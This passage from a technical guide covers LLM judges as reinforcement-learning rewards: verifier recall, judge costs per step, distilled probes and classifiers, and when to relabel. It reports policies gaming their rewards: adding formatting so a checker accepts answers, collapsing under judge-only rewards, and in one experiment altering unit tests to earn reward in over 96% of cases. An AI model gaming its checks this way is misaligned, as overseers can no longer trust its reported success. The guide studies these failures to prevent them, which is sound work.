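Even a policy that is 90% likely to be right should therefore abstain if the rule accepts less than 56% of its correct answers. Factual answers vary in wording, so a simple rule can easily accept fewer than that.

GRPO strengthens the effect. Suppose a group contains five correct answers, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". If the rule rejects all seven answers, each gets a reward of −1 and the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65. With accurate verdicts, the refusal would get an advantage of −0.44.

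The collapse probably depended on giving refusals a reward between those for right and wrong answers. When Wei and colleagues kept the judge but gave refusals −1, the same as wrong answers, the policy almost never refused. It answered 60.3% of questions correctly and 39.5% incorrectly. A rule with the same two-valued reward would still have missed correct answers, but the policy would have gained nothing by refusing. It therefore makes sense to measure the verifier's recall before giving partial credit for abstaining.

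The judge-trained policy had a truthfulness score (the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones) of 37.2 with the main test grader and 35.6 and 39.7 with two others. These similar scores show that the policy had not simply overfitted to one grader.

### Rewards from a judge without reference answers

In all these experiments, somebody had to supply reference answers. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge can do without them. Distillation means transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one. Here the small model writes a Python program to solve a maths word problem, and Qwen3-8B reads the problem and the program and answers whether the solution is correct. The reward is

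p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

where the two probabilities are the judge's for its next word. The training program sets rewards below 0.35 to 0. The judge needs to process the text only once and does not have to write anything.

The rule runs the program and compares its output with the stored answer. When Shen and colleagues combined the two rewards, they weighted them equally in the training objective, so the judge did not act as a second check on rejected answers. They used PPO for most runs. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for models with 125M and 350M parameters. The "extra questions" are about 385,000 problems without answers, compared with 7,356 that have them.

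| Reward | Galactica-125M | CodeGen-350M |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Rule on GSM8K | 30.5% | 26.9% |
| Judge on GSM8K | 29.2% | Collapsed |
| Rule and judge on GSM8K | 30.6% | 27.5% |
| Judge on extra questions | 33.1% | Collapsed |
| Rule on GSM8K, judge on extra questions | 35.1% | 31.0% |

Adding the judge to the rule made almost no difference when the questions stayed the same. The judge was useful because it could score extra questions that had no stored answers. The 125M model reached 36.0% when trained with the rule alone and correct answers for all the extra questions, less than a point more than with the rule and judge together and without those answers. The judge therefore provided most of the benefit of several hundred thousand labels.

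Judge rewards alone were less reliable. CodeGen-350M collapsed in both judge-only runs, which Shen and colleagues attribute to reward hacking, and including the rule kept training stable. The 125M model did not collapse in either of its judge-only runs, so success with one small model is weak evidence that the same judge will work for another.

Scores with the combined reward were higher, at 41.7% and 35.6%, when the unlabelled questions came from GSM-Plus. But GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K test questions, so these scores probably overstate the improvement. For a 6.7B policy, accuracy rose only from 69.1% with the rule to 70.4% with both rewards, a gain about the size of the test's standard error.

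### When a more accurate verifier helps

A much more accurate verifier can still hardly improve the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a family of small models trained to check answers, classified responses far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points. The two hybrids on DeepScaleR show the same pattern. Among stored responses that Math-Verify had wrongly rejected, general-verifier accepted 80% and the judge without extra training accepted 50%. General-verifier also had higher precision, yet the policies ended within 0.3 points of each other.

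One reason is that Math-Verify already accepts about 94% of correct answers on DeepScaleR, so even a perfect judge could accept only a few more. The policy can also adapt to the rule. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to add `\boxed{}` so that Math-Verify would accept their answers. This works for a number or a short formula, but a policy can adapt less when the reference is a phrase that the rule matches only in its exact wording.

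The choice of dataset can therefore matter more than the choice of judge. A set of problems with plain numerical answers leaves little for the judge to recover, while the problems in the *TinyV* experiments were chosen because the rule had failed on them. The rule cannot score questions that have no reference answer, so even an imperfect judge may be useful if a dataset has many of them.

The policy's strength matters because it determines what share of the rejected rollouts are correct. Suppose a rule misses 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, and a judge then recovers half of the missed answers but accepts 2% of the wrong ones. The table shows what the judge adds per 1,000 rollouts and the learning speed, relative to a perfect verifier, that Rad and colleagues' equation predicts assuming random errors and large groups.

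| Policy's accuracy | Correct answers added | Wrong answers added | Speed with the rule | Speed with the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 19 | 95% | 81% |
| 20% | 10 | 16 | 94% | 92% |
| 60% | 30 | 8 | 88% | 92% |

This judge accepts only one wrong answer in 50, but it still mostly adds errors when the policy is right 5% of the time, and helps when the policy is right 60% of the time. A stronger policy may also write answers that are harder for the rule to match, which increases the judge's benefit, but it may be better at finding the judge's weaknesses.

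A weak policy can still benefit from a hybrid if the rule rejects enough correct rollouts. In the run that Xu and colleagues regraded, about 200 of every 1,000 rollouts were correct but rejected by the rule, far more than in any row of the table. Before adding a judge, it is therefore worth running it on a few hundred of the policy's rollouts that the rule rejected and checking by hand the ones it accepts. If most of those accepted are wrong, the judge is too lenient for that policy and dataset, even if it scores well on a general benchmark.

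## Calculating what the judge costs per training step

A rule-based check usually runs in a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor, whereas a judge is a large model that has to read every response it grades. The judge's cost is easy to estimate before training because it depends only on the number of calls, their length and the price per token.

### The formula

For a judge that grades each rollout separately:

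graded rollouts = prompts × group size

calls = graded rollouts × criteria ÷ criteria per call

cost = calls × tokens per call × price per token

With 128 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, each step produces 1,024 rollouts. A judge that compares each answer with a reference needs one call per rollout, and a rubric usually needs more. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, measured grading costs on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, where each response had 11.6 criteria on average. Grading one criterion per call would take about 11,900 calls per step. With up to three criteria per call, dividing 11.6 by three gives 3.9 calls per response, but the measured average was 4.3 because the last call for a response often has fewer than three criteria left to grade.

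Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so the last line of the formula has to be calculated separately for each. Each single-criterion call to Claude Opus 4.6 used about 1,720 input tokens and about 115 output tokens. The recorded costs imply prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, one call costs 1.15 cents, and grading a whole response costs 13.3 cents.

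Judges that compare rollouts with each other need more calls. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes two such designs. Both show the judge each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. Comparing every pair in a group of n rollouts takes n(n − 1) calls, or 56 for a group of eight. Comparing one randomly chosen rollout with each of the others takes 2(n − 1), or 14. For 128 groups of eight, the totals are 7,168 and 1,792 calls, and each call contains two responses instead of one.

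### Bills for a 300-step run

The table applies the HealthBench prices to 1,024 rollouts per step over 300 steps, or 307,200 graded responses.

| Judge | Criteria per call | Price per 1,000 responses | Cost per step | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT oss 20B | Up to 3 | $0.08 | $0.08 | $25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Up to 3 | $0.45 | $0.46 | $138 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Up to 3 | $0.77 | $0.79 | $237 |
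| GPT-5.5 | 1 | $99.70 | $102 | $30,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | $133.20 | $136 | $40,900 |

Plesner and colleagues did not train any policy with the two most expensive judges, because grading every rollout would have cost too much. They used these judges to score trained policies and to measure how often the cheaper judges agreed with them. At these prices, scoring 140 test responses with Claude costs about $19, so a judge that is too expensive for training can be affordable for occasional checks.

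The prices come from a sample of 20 tasks, each graded once. The GPT oss 20B figure is what one provider charged, about a third of the list price on file. At the list price, the run would cost about $75. The Gemma 4 26B figure is a list price, because the provider did not report what it charged. Neither uncertainty is large enough to affect the comparison with Claude.

A bigger risk to the budget is that the policy learns to write longer responses. When Plesner and colleagues trained 8B policies on finance questions, the average response grew from about 2,400 tokens to 4,900. Each judge call includes the whole response, so an extra 2,500 tokens over 4.3 calls adds about 10,750 input tokens per response. In the price sample, Gemma 4 26B processed only 5,423 input tokens per response. If responses in the worked example grew by the same amount, grading a step late in the run would cost about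 three times the amount in the table.

### Why token price matters more than the number of calls

Claude's bill is about 296 times Gemma 4 26B's, but it covers only 2.7 times as many calls and 3.9 times as many tokens. The rest of the difference, a factor of about 77, comes from the average price per million tokens, which was $6.25 for Claude and $0.08 for Gemma. Plesner and colleagues also screened 52 models under the same settings, with up to three criteria per call and little reasoning. Claude still cost 79 times as much as Gemma 4 26B in that screening, at $1.43 against $0.018 for the same set of responses.

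A judge with a low price per token can still be expensive to run, because some models write far more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 is cheaper per token than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in the same screening it cost $1.06 to Sonnet's $0.86 because it wrote about 65 times as many tokens. Qwen3.5 35B, a small open-weight model, wrote nearly 590,000 tokens and cost $0.80, about 45 times as much as Gemma 4 26B. Before relying on a price list, it is therefore worth running a candidate judge on a few dozen responses and counting its output tokens.

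### Running the judge on the project's own GPUs

For a self-hosted judge, GPU time replaces the token price. Gemma 4 26B took about 0.51 seconds to grade one HealthBench rollout on an H100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, grading the 96,000 rollouts in one of Plesner and colleagues' runs would take about 14 H100-hours. In the worked example, each step needs 522 H100-seconds, or nearly nine minutes on one GPU and about 65 seconds on eight if the work divides evenly. All 300 steps need about 44 H100-hours.

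The same run costs $138 through the provider, so self-hosting is cheaper only if an H100 costs less than about $3.20 an hour. This break-even price assumes the GPU is always busy. If it is idle during rollout generation and policy updates, the judge can easily cost twice as much.

Plesner and colleagues list about 12 GPU-hours for training a 1.7B policy, 18 for a 4B policy and 24 for an 8B policy. By these figures, grading would take slightly more GPU time than training the 1.7B policy. The training figures may be too low, though, because at those rates the completed runs would account for less than a tenth of the project's 11,300 GPU-hours.

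### How long the trainer waits

GRPO cannot calculate a rollout's advantage until it has the rewards for the whole group, and a trainer that updates on the full batch has to wait for every group, so the slowest call matters more than the average one. If one call in 1,000 stalls for a minute, a step with 4,400 calls has about a 99% chance of including at least one stalled call, which could make the step up to a minute longer. A time limit with an automatic retry avoids most of this delay. If the retry also fails, the program should exclude the rollout from the update, because a reward of 0 could be a false negative.

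*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained 1.7B and 8B policies to answer questions with a search tool. A 120B judge on its own H100 graded each search. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs with the judge and 8.8 hours on four without it. The judge made the run 33% longer but increased GPU-hours by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5, because it needed a fifth GPU for the whole run.

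The delay can be much larger when the rest of the step is fast. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B policy on maths problems, and a step took about 100 seconds when the answers were already known. A 72B judge added about 80 seconds, even though it graded only the most common of the eight answers to each of 128 questions. If the delay grows in proportion to the number of calls, grading all 1,024 rollouts would add more than ten minutes.

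In a slow environment, the same delay may add little to the training time. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5B policy on simulated household tasks of up to 50 actions. A hosted model scored every action by returning the probability that it had made progress, without writing any text. Scoring 128 rollouts took about ten seconds and cost about $0.12, or less than $20 over 150 steps. On the slower of the two types of GPU used, a step took about 24 minutes, so scoring took less than 2% of the training time. The runs with scoring finished 8% to 14% sooner than runs with ordinary GRPO, because the policy learned to complete tasks in fewer actions.

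### When a program takes longer than a judge

Chen and colleagues also checked answers with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. This added about 200 seconds per step, compared with 80 for the 72B judge. Producing a proof for Lean to check takes three language models with 32B parameters each. The first translates the question and answer into Lean, with up to eight attempts. The second checks that the translation kept the meaning, and the third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof.

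The slower Lean check produced fewer false positives. On the training set, its precision was 84.5%, compared with 75.9% for the judge, but its recall was lower, at 88.0% against 96.1%. The difference in speed depends on the settings. On a separate set of 500 problems, the Lean check took 324 seconds, and a 72B judge that voted four times on each answer took 290 seconds.

Unit tests can also be slow, even though they don't use a language model. Suppose 100 of the 1,024 programs in a step loop forever. If each runs until a ten-second limit and the machine can run 20 at once, these programs alone take 50 seconds. *RollPacker* (2025), a system for speeding up this kind of training, adjusts the time limits as training runs to shorten such waits.

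### Ways to reduce the bill

**Grading fewer rollouts.** In the hybrid design, the judge grades only the rollouts that the rule rejects. If the rule accepts 60% of rollouts, this saves 60% of the judge calls. The saving is smallest for a weak policy, where the rule might accept only 5%. In the hybrid experiments with 7B policies, the judge added between 6% and 26% to training time. Other designs can skip the failures instead. Wang and colleagues' method uses the judge's scores only for rollouts with a correct final answer, so if the policy answers 20% of questions correctly, the judge needs to grade only about a fifth of the rollouts.

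Having Claude grade up to three criteria per call, with less reasoning, would cut its token use from 21,300 to about 7,900 per response and the bill in the worked example from $136 to about $42 per step. Part of the saving comes from shorter output, because the prompt for several criteria asks only for verdicts, while the single-criterion prompt also asks for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that grading all the criteria in one call tended to produce worse policies, especially with a 3B judge, but they did not test batches of three.

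**Caching the prompt.** All the judge calls for one response contain the same instructions, conversation and response. If the criteria come last, a provider can process the shared part once and charge less for reusing it. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and almost all of the input is shared, the input for 4.3 calls costs about as much as the input for 1.3 full-price calls, a saving of roughly 70%. Plesner and colleagues arranged their prompts in this order but did not measure the saving separately. The saving may be smaller if all the calls for a response start at once, before the provider has stored the shared part.

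**Caching verdicts.** Chen and colleagues stored the verdict for each pair of question and answer. As training went on, the policy repeated more of its earlier answers, and the time per step fell back towards 100 seconds. They don't report the average step time for the whole run. With 7,500 training questions and 128 per step, the first pass takes 59 steps, during which the cache saves almost nothing. The method suits short final answers, because a policy that writes longer text, such as polite replies to a dental practice, will rarely repeat a reply word for word.

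**Grading during generation.** The program can send each rollout to the judge as soon as it is complete. Generation is often the longest part of a step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured it at 49% of step time for ordinary responses and 58% for long reasoning. Generation lasts until the slowest rollouts finish, so the judge can grade the shorter ones in the meantime.

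Judging can start before a rollout is complete. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B policy to operate a computer, with a 9B judge that describes each screenshot and action and then grades the whole attempt. Writing the descriptions while the policy was still working reduced the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction. The total time per round fell by 17%, from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. This overlap saves money on rented GPUs, but not when a provider charges per token, because the number of tokens stays the same.

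A self-hosted judge can run on the same GPUs as the policy, which avoids paying for a separate GPU that is often idle, but fitting both models in GPU memory is difficult. *RollPacker* keeps at least half of the judge's parameters in the computer's main memory and loads them in stages while the GPU is calculating. In tests that included a 7B policy, its reward scheduling made training steps up to 1.25 times as fast.

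All of these methods still require paying for a model to grade new rollouts. If an expensive judge's verdicts are worth having, a team can instead buy a few hundred and train its own small judge on them.

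## Paying for judgements once and reusing them

To reuse stored judgements in later runs, a team needs a way to score new responses with them. How well that works depends on what the team stored.

### What can be stored

| Stored material | Use in a new run | What it cannot score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers and rubrics | A rule or judge compares each new response with them | Prompts that have no reference or rubric |
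| Labels or ratings of responses | Training data for a small judge, which then scores new responses | Nothing directly, and the small judge may fail on unfamiliar kinds of response |
| Scoring programs written by a language model | The programs run on each new response | Qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as whether an explanation is sound |
| Preference pairs | Training data for a reward model, or for the policy itself | Whether a response is correct, as opposed to better than another |
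| Demonstrations | Examples to imitate, or training data for a model that recognises similar responses | Whether a new response is correct |

In the dental-appointment example, the stored answer "14 March, 3.30 pm" can be used to score any number of new responses to the same email, but not responses to other emails. A rule or judge still has to compare each response with the stored answer.

A project may not need a reference for every prompt. In one experiment, *DecomposeRL* used true verdicts for 10% of its training claims. For the rest, it rewarded rollouts that agreed with the majority verdict of their group. The 7B policy averaged 84.6% on nine test sets, compared with 86.3% when every claim had a true verdict. But on CoverBench, which tests claims against long documents, accuracy was 62.5% with all the verdicts, 54.3% with half and 60.6% with a tenth. Each setting was run only once,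 so it is hard to predict how many references a new project could leave out.

### A probe on a small frozen model

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations. The probe judge in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* grades one criterion at a time. A program puts the question, the response and the criterion into a prompt for Qwen3-1.7B, whose parameters stay frozen. The model processes the prompt without writing anything. The program then takes the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes internally, from one layer at the last token. A linear classifier converts it into the probability that the response meets the criterion:

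p = σ(a · h + b)

h is the hidden state, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets only a and b, using yes/no labels from GPT-4o. The reward is the average of these probabilities across the rubric, weighted by the importance of each criterion. The prompt rewords negative criteria so that "yes" always means the response avoided the fault, which prevents the sign errors that negative weights can cause.

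The table compares the probe with two other ways of getting a verdict from the same model, on 600 responses to science questions. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, measured against GPT-4o's labels.

| Judge model | Written verdict | Probability of "yes" against "no" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
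| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The 1.7B model's written verdicts were far too lenient. They accepted a criterion that GPT-4o had marked as unmet in 33.7% of all decisions, compared with 6.7% for the probe. The probe rejected more criteria that GPT-4o had marked as met, at 9.0% against 4.2% for the written verdicts.

The comparison favours the probe, because only the probe had trained on GPT-4o's labels. Fine-tuning the 1.7B model on such labels raised the score of its written verdicts to 0.708. On a second, more uniform dataset, written verdicts after fine-tuning scored higher than the probe, with a weighted accuracy of 0.902 against 0.875. However, the probe needs few labels, reaching 0.805 with 100 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000.

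The next experiment used probes as the reward for a 4B policy, trained with GRPO in groups of four. GPT-4o scored the trained policies on 100 new prompts.

| Reward | Policy's rubric score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
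| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

Training with the 1.7B probe produced the highest score, but the interval overlaps with that of the 8B judge's written verdicts, and each reward had only one training run. GPT-4o both supplied the probe's labels and graded the final test, which probably favoured the probe. The result is good evidence that the probe can replace the 8B judge here, but weak evidence that it trains a better policy.

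The difference in computation is much clearer. The 8B judge used 24.98 hours of judging time, 10.7 times the probe's 2.33 hours. The whole run took only 1.26 times as long with the 8B judge (11.2 hours, against 8.9 with the probe), because judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of each training step was unaffected.

The 8B probe agreed most closely with GPT-4o on stored responses but produced the worst of the trained policies. In eight groups saved late in training, it gave all four rollouts almost the same reward, which gave GRPO little training signal. The sample is small, but it suggests checking before training whether the probe gives different rewards to several responses to the same prompt.

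Labelling the 500 responses behind the 1.7B probe cost $2.43, or about half a cent each. The run scored 25,600 rollouts up to the checkpoint in the table. Grading them all with GPT-4o at the same price would have cost about $124, so the labels saved more than they cost within one run.

### Replacing a 32B judge across several runs

*DecomposeRL* provides a break-even calculation for a much larger judge. Its standard set-up used one H100 to train the 7B policy and another to run a 32B judge. A run took 120 hours, or 240 GPU-hours. The alternative set-up replaced the judge with eight small classifiers, each trained for one task, such as deciding whether the evidence answers a question. The classifiers share a 400M-parameter text encoder and fit on the policy's GPU. With them, a run took 48 hours on one H100.

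Training the classifiers took about 24 GPU-hours, so the totals for K runs are

32B judge: 240 × K GPU-hours

distilled judges: 24 + 48 × K GPU-hours

The distilled judges save 192 GPU-hours per run, so they make up for the 24 GPU-hours spent training them after an eighth of a run. But those 24 GPU-hours do not include producing the labels, which came from earlier calls to the 32B judge. The classifiers needed between about 1,200 and 250,000 labels each. If a team has to complete one run with the 32B judge to collect them, K runs take 240 + 24 + 48 × (K − 1) GPU-hours in total, and the saving starts with the second run.

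| Runs | 32B judge every time | Distilled judges, labels already available | Distilled judges, first run supplies the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 72 | 264 |
| 2 | 480 | 120 | 312 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 264 | 456 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 504 | 696 |

The policy trained with the distilled judges was slightly less accurate, averaging 85.8% on the nine test sets instead of 86.3%. Accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.0% on CoverBench and from 77.0% to 76.4% on LLM-AggreFact, another collection of claims to check. These are single runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. A drop this small matters little when a team is comparing learning rates or prompts, and the team can still use the 32B judge for the final run.

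### Scoring programs written by a language model

A large model can also write its grading criteria as code. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) describes a system called PAJAMA, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 Python functions based on ten rubrics. Each function takes a question and a response and returns a score. One checks whether the response stays on topic by comparing word frequencies, and subtracts points if the text breaks off.

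To compare two responses, PAJAMA puts each function's scores on a common scale, and the function abstains if its two scores are close. PAJAMA keeps the functions that do best on 500 labelled examples and combines their votes, with weights estimated from how often the functions agree. Across five datasets of preference pairs, the functions chose the preferred response 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5. A 13B judge was about as accurate as the functions but 47 times slower.

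Huang and colleagues then used the programs to label 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and trained 3B reward models on the labels. The table compares these models with ones trained on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs.

| Dataset and labels | Labelling cost | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus, programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8% |
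| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM, programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6% |

The programs' labels were 45 to 50 times cheaper. Reward models trained on them scored 5 to 7 points worse on the original datasets but about 4 points better on RewardBench. However, none of the four models did much better on RewardBench than the 50% expected from guessing which of two responses is better. On its difficult chat questions, the model trained on the programs' Prometheus labels was right only 30% of the time.

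The saving also depends on GPT-4's price. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 responses on HealthBench. At that rate, grading the 40,000 responses in these pairs would cost about $18. The comparison is rough because the texts and rubrics differ, but a cheap modern judge would remove most of the programs' price advantage.

The researchers did not train a policy with either the programs or the reward models. Programs that measure surface features may be easy for a policy to exploit. When the researchers added formatting such as lists and emojis to one of two equally good responses, the programs' verdict changed in 23.1% of cases. A coding agent then removed the bonuses for lists and headings, which reduced this to 13.7%. Being able to edit the code is useful, but after this edit the formatted response won 53.3% of the comparisons, up from 48.9%, so each edit needs its own test.

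### A 150M grader for open-ended writing

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with PrefBERT, a grader with 150M parameters. PrefBERT was trained on about 19,000 responses with quality ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It takes a reference answer and a new response as input and predicts the response's rating, which is used as the reward.

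The researchers used it to train 1.5B and 3B policies on about 29,500 prompts, including requests for explanations and general instructions. They compared it with a 3B reward model that needs no reference, and with two older measures of similarity to the reference, ROUGE-L (which measures shared word sequences) and BERTScore (which compares the meanings of words in context). They also fine-tuned the policies directly on the reference answers. The table shows the results for the 3B policy, with ratings out of 5.

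| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| 3B reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the policy trained with PrefBERT and the one trained with the 3B reward model almost equally. People strongly preferred the PrefBERT policy because the other policy's answers were nearly three times as long. The longer answers also added about ten hours to training, in addition to the larger reward model's own computation.

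The size of PrefBERT's gain in the human ratings is uncertain. Four of the paper's authors rated responses to 150 prompts without seeing which model had written them. The paper gives PrefBERT an overall rating of 3.36, but its ratings on the three datasets are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5. The overall rating should not be lower than all three, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If the dataset ratings are right, the gain over the untrained model is about 0.3 points instead of 0.15.

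For the 1.5B policy, training with PrefBERT as the reward raised GPT-4's rating from 3.21 to 3.74, while training with ROUGE-L and BERTScore lowered it to 2.62 and 2.47. All three rewards used the same stored references, so the quality ratings used to train PrefBERT made the difference. PrefBERT is a good option when a project already has reference answers for its writing tasks. It cannot score replies to a prompt that has no reference answer, and it may give a low score to a good reply that takes a different approach from the reference.

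### Imitating stored answers or grading new ones

A team can also skip the reward and train the policy directly on stored data. Supervised fine-tuning uses reference answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods can run entirely offline, without generating or grading rollouts during training. In semi-online training, the policy periodically generates a new batch of responses, which a judge turns into new pairs. GRPO is online because it grades the current policy's responses at every step.

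Offline training is cheaper, but it cannot correct mistakes that are missing from the stored data. Suppose a stored pair contains a polite reply and a rude one, both with the right appointment time. Training on this pair may make the policy more polite, but it would not discourage the policy from giving the wrong appointment time.

In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues trained an 8B policy to answer questions from retrieved documents. Their results on the CRAG benchmark, given in the table, show the difference between imitating stored answers and using them to grade new ones.

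| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Fine-tuning, with "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model could not answer | 48.4% | 33.1% |
| Online, wrong answers and refusals both earn −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% |
| Online, refusals earn 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% |

The first online run and ordinary fine-tuning both relied on reference answers and gave the policy no reason to refuse. The online run's accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher than fine-tuning's. Without retrieved documents, the gap was 13.9 points, and fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 40.1% to 28.9%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know teaches it to make up answers.

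Two earlier methods that learn from preference data, RLHF and RLKF, fell between fine-tuning and the best online run. RLHF answered 52.7% of questions correctly and 39.7% wrongly, while RLKF answered 49.5% correctly and 30.6% wrongly. The comparison does not isolate the effect of online training, because the methods also reward refusals differently. The last two rows of the table show how much the reward for refusals matters on its own.

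Offline labels can also take a lot of compute. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses per question to find the questions that the model could not answer. GRPO with groups of eight would use that many rollouts in 32 passes through the data.

### Adding demonstrations to a verifiable reward

A rule can check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether it looks like something a careful programmer would write. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use stored demonstrations to add this second signal. They train a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that a response is a demonstration and not the policy's own work. The reward is

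r = v × D

where v is 1 if the response passes the verifiable check and 0 if not, and D is the discriminator's estimate. A response that fails the check earns nothing, however natural it looks.

The discriminator keeps training as the policy changes. If it sees equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs, its ideal estimate for a response with some feature is

D = share of demonstrations with the feature / (share of demonstrations + share of policy outputs)

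In one experiment, a policy trained without the discriminator gave more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. If tone were the only difference, an ominous story would get D = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50) = 0.17, and any other story 0.90/(0.90 + 0.50) = 0.64. Once only 10% of the policy's stories were ominous, both kinds would get 0.5, so D would no longer favour either.

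Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

| Task and policy | Demonstrations | Result with the discriminator | Verifiable reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs, 7B | 22,000 human fixes | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with small edits like those in human fixes | Similar accuracy, but the policy often rewrote the whole program |
| Writing stories, 8B | 25,000 human stories | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22% | Slightly higher win rate, but less varied stories |
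| Arithmetic with a flawed check, 3B | 15,000 prompts with solutions from o4-mini | True accuracy rose from 20% to about 60%, with about 1% cheating | More than 96% cheating |

For the stories, the "verifiable" reward was a language model's choice between the policy's story and a human one. In the arithmetic task, the policy had to return a solution and an unchanged test file, but it could earn the reward by altering the tests. About 10% of the demonstrations contained the same cheat. The policy briefly cheated more often around step 30, then almost stopped. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had learned to recognise cheating as typical of the policy. A stronger penalty on drift from the starting model did not prevent the cheating.

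The discriminator did not replace the check. When it was the only reward, the bug-fixing policy made small edits but did not become more accurate. The method also saves less than the other forms of reuse. The demonstrations need to be obtained only once, but the discriminator starts as a second copy of the policy's starting model and trains throughout the run, comparing the demonstrations with the policy's current output. A hosted model also had to summarise each story, because a discriminator trained on the full text relied heavily on length.

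### When to relabel

Labels on responses go out of date as the policy changes, because they cover only the kinds of response that existed at the time of labelling, whereas a reference answer stays correct. On the science questions, the 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when responses from two other model families were added to the test. Half of the larger test was the original responses, so the probe probably did even worse on the new ones. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical labels.

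Labels that describe the policy can go out of date during a single training run. Wei and colleagues used their list of unanswerable questions in the online reward, giving +1 for "I don't know" and −1 for any other response to those questions, even a correct answer. Suppose the policy has since learned to answer one of the questions, and a group of eight responses contains two correct answers and six refusals. Each correct answer gets an advantage of −1.73, whereas the ordinary reward of +1 for a correct answer and 0 for a refusal would give it +1.73. Adding the list lowered the truthfulness score (correct minus wrong answers) from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the list staying fixed while the policy's knowledge changed.

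A team should therefore collect new labels before using a small judge with a different model family, subject or rubric format. During a long run, it can send about 100 recent rollouts to the model that supplied the original labels and compare that model's verdicts with the small judge's. This costs about 50 cents at the probe's labelling price and gives about 750 criterion labels. If agreement is several points lower than on the original test responses, the team should relabel.

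Rewards that bunch near the maximum are another reason to check the small judge against the original labeller. If the labeller still clearly distinguishes those rollouts, the small judge needs new training data. If it doesn't, the policy may have learned to meet the rubric, and new labels under the same rubric will not help.

The new labels should come from the current policy's rollouts, including some that the small judge scored highly, since training will make wrongly rewarded responses more common. Keeping the old labels in the training set helps the judge recognise earlier mistakes if they return. A team that already runs a large judge can save every verdict with its response and training step. Unlike a single batch labelled before training, those records cover the policy's output at every stage of the run.

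## Deciding how accurate the judge must be

A cheap or distilled judge usually makes more mistakes than the frontier model it replaces. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner et al.), the source of the HealthBench grading prices, measures how much the choice of judge affects the trained policy.

### Twelve judges on medical tasks

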